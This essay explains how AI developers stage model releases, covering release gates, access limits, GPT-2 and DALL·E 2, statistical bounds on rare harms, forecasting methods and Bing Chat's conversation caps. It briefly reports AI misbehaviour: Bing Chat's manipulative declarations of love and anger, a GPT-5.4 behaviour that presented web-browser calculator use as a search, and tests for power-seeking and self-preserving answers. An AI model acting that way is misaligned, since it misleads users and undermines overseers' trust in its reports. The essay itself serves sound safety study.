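# Letting safety evidence set the pace of AI releases when competitors are shipping

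## What it means to let evidence set the speed of a release

Staged release means giving an AI model to successively larger or less restricted groups instead of to everyone at once. OpenAI used the phrase in 2019 to describe how it published its language model GPT-2, smallest version first. Most leading models now stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The phrase therefore now covers almost any release that starts narrow and widens later. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that sell the most advanced models in the EU, includes staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer can limit API access to vetted users, widen it gradually based on monitoring, and hold back the model's weights at first. The weights are the numbers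 that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

### A date or a result

In a date-led release, managers fix the launch day and testers do what they can in the time left. If a test overruns, the company shortens it or launches without the result. In an evidence-led release, the company gives the model to the next group of users only when tests produce a stated result, and it moves the date if that result is late or bad. Real releases mix the two, since every company plans around dates. The difference shows when test results are disappointing and the company has to either delay the release or lower its standard. An evidence-led release can also go out early if the model meets its conditions early.

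The stated condition is called a release gate. *SAGE* (2026), a technical proposal for controlling high-impact generative AI, describes an unusually strict one. Before launch, software compiles a record of the exact model version, its estimated risk and risk limit in each domain, unresolved problems, the earlier version to fall back on, and an expiry date. Independent security and safety approvers must sign the record. The model stays offline if any estimate exceeds its limit or a signature is missing, and any material change to the model cancels the approval.

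Exact release conditions are hard to write for AI. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk from Microsoft, Burns (2025) explained that new models are rarely clearly "working" or "broken". A change makes some answers better and others worse, so a release decision has to rest on rates and probabilities, and somebody has to decide how many failures are too many. Signatories of the European Commission's code agree to do much of this in writing. As a rule, they define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin for errors in their own testing, and tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for release would no longer hold.

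A gate without a stated condition is only a delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next frontier model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." That sets a date for the decision, but nobody outside the company can check the judgement behind "satisfied". OpenAI was similarly loose about its model GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would widen access to the model's full hacking abilities once it was confident of "the right calibration". Such pauses can still do good, because engineers can use the time to fix things, but they can end on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned.

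### Four things a developer can limit

The most obvious way to limit a release is to restrict who has access. Under trusted access, a developer gives a more capable or less restricted model only to vetted users. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

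A developer can also cap how much each person uses the model, for example by limiting the number of messages per day. A cap slows down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts and reduces the load on the servers.

A company can also limit which functions it releases, for example by withholding fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data, which can weaken a model's refusals) or the ability to operate other software. It can close off whole subjects with a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would also flag harmless questions, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

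Finally, the developer decides how fast to loosen each of these limits, and can loosen some sooner than others. A company might open a model to everyone in a week and leave its riskiest functions off for a year.

All four limits depend on the developer keeping the model on its own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an older idea of the researcher Toby Shevlane, "structured access", in which a controlled interface lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The same control lets the developer roll back a released model or update by replacing it with the earlier version. Publishing the weights ends this control irreversibly. Copies spread to computers the developer doesn't know about, and, as the think tank CFG's *Beyond the binary* warns, others can retrain them to get round the built-in safeguards. A developer that plans to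 publish weights can still release the model in stages first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends a period of beta testing or hosted fine-tuning, during which the company watches how real users use the model and patches the problems it finds.

### One model, five stages

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Alder. Its own staff use it first. Engineers write code with it, and a safety team runs automated tests for dangerous abilities such as finding security holes in software. The evidence consists of test scores, logs and complaints from colleagues. Only insiders can block the model's use at this point, and outsiders know little about how they decide. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and cite research suggesting that developers may largely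 lack formal governance of that decision.

Outside contractors and government institutes then test Alder for days or weeks. They spend much of that time looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Their findings depend heavily on how long they have. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty on Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute had nonetheless made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window.

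Testers of this kind can seldom forbid a launch; they report their findings, and the developer decides. The Commission's code requires a signatory to explain whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision, but the signatory can still overrule them. A government may have more influence, although the terms of its review can be unclear. OpenAI submitted Astra for review by the US government under a voluntary agreement, the details of which remain unpublished, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). Alder's developer publishes a system card at launch that describes its tests, the risks and the safeguards.

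Next, a few dozen vetted organisations get Alder under trusted access. Their real work tests the model on long tasks and messy company data, and reveals mistakes that no test designer thought of. This stage provides little evidence about misuse, because vetted users have little reason to attack the model. The developer can stop the release here or drop a partner, and partners can leave.

The next stage is capped public access, where anyone can sign up but there is a daily limit and some functions are turned off. For the first time, the developer sees what strangers do, including people who mean harm, and how often its classifiers block innocent requests. Very rare failures may still go unseen because there are few users. The developer also has to keep records to learn from this stage. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to catch attacks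 spread over many separate requests.

Whoever can say no at this stage will face colleagues who want the cap removed. The Commission's code addresses this conflict with an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. This is one of the arrangements that together count as fulfilling the code's rule on responsibilities.

With general availability, any customer may use Alder. The developer now gets evidence from incidents and abuse reports, and can still restrict the model, roll it back or withdraw it. In Europe a regulator can intervene as well. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name, dates the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act from August 2, 2026. The best evidence about a model tends to arrive when it is hardest to act on. Withdrawing Alder now would break products that customers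 have built on it, while halting it during internal use would have inconvenienced some engineers.

### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals' launches are the most visible pressure. In the week OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A company that waits while others ship may lose customers permanently. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and partly to avoid starting a race. Amodei said the decision had "real commercial consequences".

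Revenue and investors add to the pressure to release quickly. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic as trying to loosen some of the safeguards from the first release of Mythos and Fable. This is weaker evidence of investor pressure than it looks, because Anthropic had said in June that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it planned to narrow them. Product deadlines add a less visible pressure. Once a sales team has promised a feature for a certain month, a test that runs into the next month becomes a problem for people who have never read its results. BISI identifies some pressure in the other direction, since a developer's reputation suffers if its system causes harm.

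The remaining source of pressure is computing capacity, and it is the easiest to misread.

### When a slow rollout is not caution

Large models need many specialised chips to serve each user, and a company may not have enough of them on launch day. A gradual rollout then makes sense whether or not the model is dangerous, and people waiting for access can't tell whether the delay is due to safety or capacity. Both reasons also apply to ordinary software. Adobe's *Gradual rollout*, a guide for its customers, recommends the practice because it limits the harm from a fault and lets the servers keep up.

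Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only to selected partners in April 2026, which set off an argument about whether safety had limited the release. Anthropic said safety was its only motive. Sceptics wondered whether the company could have handled the demand, and Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote that the accusation grew louder as Anthropic's services became less reliable. OpenAI repeated the suggestion in a note to investors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, but the note is weak evidence because OpenAI was a competitor advertising its own supply of chips. Anthropic could also have faced both a shortage of chips and a real danger. When OpenAI itself first released Astra to a limited set of business customers, it gave safety reasons, and a spokesperson told Forlini that the limited start would also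 give the company time to add computing capacity.

The public release of Fable 5 is clearer, because Anthropic stated what each limit was for. The classifiers were for safety, while the limits on subscribers were for capacity. The company planned to include the model in subscription plans for about two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had enough computing power. It moved the end date more than once, and from July 20 it made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans, up to half of a subscriber's usage limit. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, a rival's launch led Anthropic to loosen a usage cap within weeks, but this did not lower any safety standard, because the cap had never been a safety measure.

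A rough way to tell limits set out of caution from other limits is to check whether customers can pay to remove them. Customers who paid for Fable 5 by usage had full access from the first day. A limit that anyone can pay to remove does little to stop a determined attacker. A limit is more likely to be a precaution if it stays in place for every unvetted customer at any price.

### Whether staging is needed at all

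In the blog post *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman doubted that staging a release matters much. The post says staging "seems superfluous" if a developer's tests reliably draw out a model's dangerous abilities and the developer leaves a margin in case the tests missed something, builds safeguards that withstand attack, and monitors what users type and what data they fine-tune on. Such a developer already knows what it would learn from a narrow release. The post adds that most new models improve only slightly on what is already public, so staging has no large jump to smooth out.

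In the same post, Stein-Perlman gives the main reply, which is that no developer yet seemed to do all those other things well, and that staging becomes more important where testing and misuse prevention are weak. A commenter objected that small jumps make staging unnecessary only if the model also has no unpatched flaws that somewhat broader testing would catch. The commenter thought the case for staging was strongest for models whose weights a company plans to publish, because a missed flaw in those models is permanent.

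Later evidence favours the reply. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Defences have improved since, but when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That depends on monitoring after release, which is easier with fewer users. The jumps between models are also no longer reliably small. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI's Astra scored 66% with the standard set-up, against 7.8% for the company's previous best model. Stein-Perlman had expected staging to matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged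 able, under the right conditions, to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight.

Staging has limits. Models with published weights trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the same *International AI Safety Report* update, so holding back a dangerous ability gives people months to prepare for it. A developer also learns nothing from a narrow release if nobody monitors it. Stein-Perlman tentatively advised developers to start without fine-tuning or powerful add-on software, or else to give fuller access only to trusted users and as many others as they can monitor closely, and then to "actually monitor them closely".

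## How much a limited release can show: GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and the image generator DALL·E 2 in stages in 2022, and published a record of each release. Both models eventually became available to everyone, with no disaster along the way. How much that proves depends on what OpenAI could observe while few people had access, and on simple arithmetic about rare events.

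### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. The company had built four versions but at first published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that larger versions wrote more reliably, so the schedule let OpenAI use what it learned from a smaller model to make decisions about a larger one.

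Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled people acting out of ideology or curiosity, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. On the forums it found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone was doing so. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by the May release. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning.

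This evidence was weakest for the well-funded groups, which Solaiman and colleagues thought were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. They also wrote that such groups are very hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them, so the "minimal evidence of misuse" they reported was mostly about amateurs.

Four outside partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model, which is the clearest case in the episode of a measurement bearing on a decision. Other results weighed against release. A terrorism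 research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It released the model anyway, and published the detector to help others improve on it.

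OpenAI set GPT-2's release schedule before the evidence came in, and it never used the right to stop that it had reserved. In August it planned to release the full model "in a few months" and said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change this. It did not say what finding would be bad enough. By then more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November larger language models were already public, so withholding the full model protected less and less. OpenAI still kept to its original plan, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reflected the reception.

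OpenAI also could not undo any stage of GPT-2's release, because each one put another set of weights on the internet, and it could not track how often people used them or for what. Stability AI later had even less control over the pace of its release. In 2022 it tried to stage the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering access through its own servers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

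### DALL·E 2: from 200 users to 1.5 million

OpenAI could see much more of how people used DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, because that model stayed on its servers. In the spring of 2022 the company opened it to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and on May 18 it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images so far. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved.

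Multiplying the two figures gives a confirmed violation rate below 0.015%, or at most about 1 in 6,700. This rate covers only images that people downloaded or shared, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 3 million that was. If people had downloaded or shared all 3 million, reviewers would have confirmed at most about 450 violations. A confirmed violation could be fairly mild, since the policy banned adult and political images as well as violent ones.

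Jang wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence. In July OpenAI said that during the preview it had started rejecting uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, made its filters more accurate, and refined its monitoring. It had also made the people in the images more diverse, and in an internal evaluation users were 12 times more likely to notice diversity after the change. The company said these improvements gave it the confidence to invite more users. On July 20 it announced that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022).

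At 1,000 people a week, inviting a million people would have taken 19 years. The July expansion was therefore a leap in scale, and OpenAI gave no number that the preview had to reach first. Its announcements described better safeguards but gave no new violation rate to compare with May's. Money probably mattered too. The July launch introduced paid credits, and in the timeline in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI says pricing made it possible to take on over a million users. By September, when the waiting list ended, 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day, enough to match the preview's entire output through mid-May in about a day and a half.

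DALL·E 2 is still the better example of conditional expansion. Early users reported problems, and OpenAI changed the product in response before widening access. But the company could not learn from a few thousand people how often a very rare event would happen among millions.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose a model causes serious harm in some unknown fraction *p* of conversations, and a trial of *n* independent conversations produces no harm at all. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is large, a clean trial would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean trial less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, the largest value that survives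 is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications in a sample larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a lower one.

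In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 users each hold 20 conversations a day with a chatbot for 14 days, for a total of 280,000 conversations. If none of them causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 3/280,000, or about 1 in 93,000. The developer then opens the chatbot to the public, who hold 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 93,000, about 1,070 of those would be harmful every day, and a trial with no harmful conversations is consistent with that rate.

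To bring the bound down to 1 in 10 million, the developer needs 30 million clean conversations. The original 1,000 users would take 1,500 days (a little over four years) to produce them, while a million users would take a day and a half.

| Trial with no harm seen | Conversations | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful conversations still possible per day, at 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users for 14 days | 280,000 | 1 in 93,000 | 1,070 |
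| 1,000 users for a year | 7.3 million | 1 in 2.4 million | 41 |
| 1,000 users for 1,500 days | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 million users for 1.5 days | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 million users for 14 days | 280 million | 1 in 93 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A small trial is also very likely to reveal common failures. If the chatbot caused harm once in 10,000 conversations, there would be about 28 cases in the 280,000, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible.

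A small first stage gives a developer no more information per conversation than a large one, but it limits the harm done before the developer can react to a problem. That is the reason not to skip it, even though the table might suggest going straight to a million users. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 93,000 and the company needs a full day to notice a problem and switch the model off. With 1,000 users, a harmful conversation occurs about every five days, so the company will probably have stopped the trial before a second one. With a million users, about 214 harmful conversations take place during that day.

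### Where the sum goes wrong

The rule holds only if somebody notices every harmful conversation. If the developer's monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of them, the bound from a clean record becomes 3/(*dn*). With a detection rate of 10%, the bound in the illustration worsens from 1 in 93,000 to 1 in 9,300, and the public could have over 10,000 harmful conversations a day. GPT-2 was close to the worst case because OpenAI could not count uses, which left *n* unknown, and its *d* for state-backed groups was close to zero.

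A developer can estimate *d* by adding known harmful conversations to the logs and checking how many the monitors find. It cannot do this for a kind of harm that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI missed such a harm in April 2025 when it ran A/B tests of a GPT-4o update, comparing two versions on live users. User complaints are no substitute, because nobody knows how many people were harmed and did not complain. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in.

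Conversations are not independent either. One person's 20 chats a day are likely to be about similar things, and if a model is dangerous mainly to a certain kind of person, the rule should be applied to the number of people rather than the number of conversations. If 1,000 people use the model and none is harmed, the rule excludes only rates above 3 in 1,000 people, so up to 3,000 of a million users could still be harmed.

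It also matters who gets early access. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public wants to do harm. A random sample of 1,000 people would include one such person on average, and would include none about 37% of the time. Vetting is designed to exclude such people altogether. DALL·E 2's first 200 users were trusted artists and researchers, and the organisations that Anthropic selected for Project Glasswing in 2026 were an even more unusual group. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access, to bring in a wider range of uses, including ones the developer hadn't imagined. This could also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But a third party wouldn't knowingly admit people who want to do harm either.

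Criminals can also adapt by repeating a request, which raises their chance of success. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When they took the most predictable answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A trial in which everyone asks once would have made that model look safe. Usage caps limit repeated attempts, so they are worth keeping after the first stage.

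A 14-day trial cannot reveal harm that takes six weeks to develop, however many people take part. When a study reports zero side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of drug trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Adding users to a limited release means more people are studied, but not for longer.

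Finally, some harms are unacceptable even at a low rate. Suppose a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, and society would not accept even one a year. At 100 million conversations a day, one a year is 1 in 36.5 billion conversations. The developer would need about 110 billion clean conversations to show that the rate is below that, which would take three years of full public use, or 15,000 years with the original 1,000 users. A trial that large would expose people to the danger it was supposed to rule out. A limited release therefore can't supply the main evidence about this kind of danger, and the developer has to rely on tests of what the model can do and on attempts to break its safeguards.

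### Driverless cars have a better denominator

Engineers testing driverless cars met an easier version of this problem earlier, because miles are fairly uniform and serious crashes are hard to overlook. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars were safe. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. This is the 3/*n* rule again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, and that test-driving alone could not show the cars were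 safe before they went on sale.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since covered almost that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, by its own count. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. Waymo got this strong evidence only after years of expanding gradually from city to city.

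Waymo's figures for single cities show how the rule works in practice. The company reports no crashes of this severity in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so both appear as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles it had driven 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of about 0.045 crashes per million miles. That is far below the human benchmark of 0.15, so the reduction is real. In Atlanta it had driven only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta data therefore can't rule out that Waymo drives worse than people do. The Los Angeles data make that implausible, but a company with only the Atlanta data should not claim to drive more safely than people.

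Even here the comparison has gaps. Waymo says no perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers exists, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same as the miles add up, but the software, cities and weather all change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor conceded that this assumption is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company's claim fails even when every past mile counts in full, the claim must be too optimistic.

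Safety is harder to measure for chatbots than for Waymo's cars. One conversation may be a request for a recipe and another a week's work on a company's network, so a count of conversations mixes very different risks. Waymo's cars record their own collisions, and US rules require the company to report any crash with an alleged injury, but a chatbot's developer may never learn what a user did with an answer. Most of the things that could go wrong with a chatbot also have no obvious human benchmark.

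### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If waiting for rare failures takes too long, a developer can try to predict them from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each test question's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. A conventional test records only pass or fail, while elicitation probabilities can show that one passed question is a thousand times more likely than another to produce the bad behaviour.

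Most of the risk comes from the few worst questions, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in how much worse they get. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, predicts that for many distributions the highest score will rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

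In an invented example, the worst of 100 test questions produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 questions does so once in 1,000 attempts. Extending the line gives about 1 in 180 for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1 in 49 for the worst of 100,000. A conventional test with one answer per question would very probably have found nothing with 100 or 1,000 questions.

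To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is the dangerous kind of error because it encourages a release that should wait. In a separate test, the method also predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

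A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, although it is far better than having no estimate. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful instructions. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but a real one may be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test and deployment questions come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. They suggested running the forecast continuously after launch to predict how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could use this to decide when to widen access, doing so only while the forecast for the next, larger group stayed below a limit set in advance.

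Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They made a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity as it ran, then collected harmful answers from the copy, which produced them often. To correct for this, they divided each answer's weight by how much likelier the copy was to write it than the original, so an answer that was 1,000 times likelier counted for one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that innocent rewording of a question could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a reassuring result for one phrasing may not hold for another.

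In 2026, OpenAI used a more direct method, simulating a release with old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. Models also had trouble distinguishing the simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

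The rehearsal predicted changes in banned content better than OpenAI's usual method, which is to test a new model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says it uses that method for launch decisions. For categories of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the usual method correctly predicted whether the problem would grow or shrink 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the rehearsal was right 92% of the time. The rehearsal's estimates of the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

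The rehearsal underestimated one behaviour in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages when the actual rate was 35.2. The behaviour was fairly harmless (the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search), but an error of that size in a dangerous category could be serious. Williams and colleagues traced most of it to differences between their test set-up and the live product, which they consider fixable. Over all 20 categories, the rehearsal did not predict significantly better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better in categories where the rate really changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also used a method that the researchers had changed after the model's release, although they finalised the forecasts before looking at the results.

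For common failures, this kind of rehearsal can replace much of a small trial. A million replays without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 330,000, which is better than the two-week trial with 1,000 users, and the public would see no bad answers. Rehearsal does little for very rare failures. OpenAI says its practical limit is about 1 case in 200,000 messages. It also says that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would be ten times a day at 100 million conversations daily, would probably not show up in a million replays.

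Researchers are working on that gap. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to failures in AI agents, because a one-in-a-billion failure can become frequent when a billion people run agents continuously. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models run up extreme computing costs, without access to their internal workings. It covered ten open models and two leading commercial ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that its worst failures can be forecast more accurately.

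All these methods need realistic questions, but old conversations contain few requests for things the older model couldn't do. When a new model can suddenly run a company's network or find unknown security flaws, the developer has no past traffic showing what people will ask of it, and a small live release may be the only way to collect some.

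## Bing Chat and Grok: limits added after the harm

Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's company, each restricted a chatbot only after it had failed in public. Microsoft capped the length of conversations with Bing Chat in February 2023, ten days after launch. xAI switched off part of its chatbot Grok in July 2025, after it had praised Hitler, and restricted it again in January 2026, after it had produced enormous numbers of sexualised images of real people.

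### A preview with no limit on conversation length

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, on February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In the launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) quoted its chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling search the largest software category of all. Google dominated that category, and *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes how openly Nadella enjoyed the challenge. Google demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, the next day, and Google's share price fell after people noticed a mistake in one answer. *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (OnMSFT, 2023) says that the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton found several errors in Microsoft's demonstration too, although Microsoft had recorded the searches a day early and had time to check them.

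Microsoft partly staged the release by admitting people from a waiting list, but it did not limit how long they could talk to the chatbot, and the trouble came from long conversations. Prakash (2023) described an exchange in which Bing Chat wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist. Fortune (2023) recounted a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose in which the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, said it loved him and claimed that he was unhappily married.

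In response, Microsoft wrote in a blog post about the first week that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company also reported that 71% of the feedback on the new Bing's answers was positive. That figure was about summarised search answers, so it had little bearing on long chats.

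Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended the open preview, telling Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft before launch that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal.

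### Eight increases in 15 weeks

On February 17 Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show how few people the cap would inconvenience, but to choose between a cap of five and a cap of ten, Microsoft needed to know how often conversations went wrong at each length.

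Users complained about the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | no cap | no cap |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Around March 14 | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

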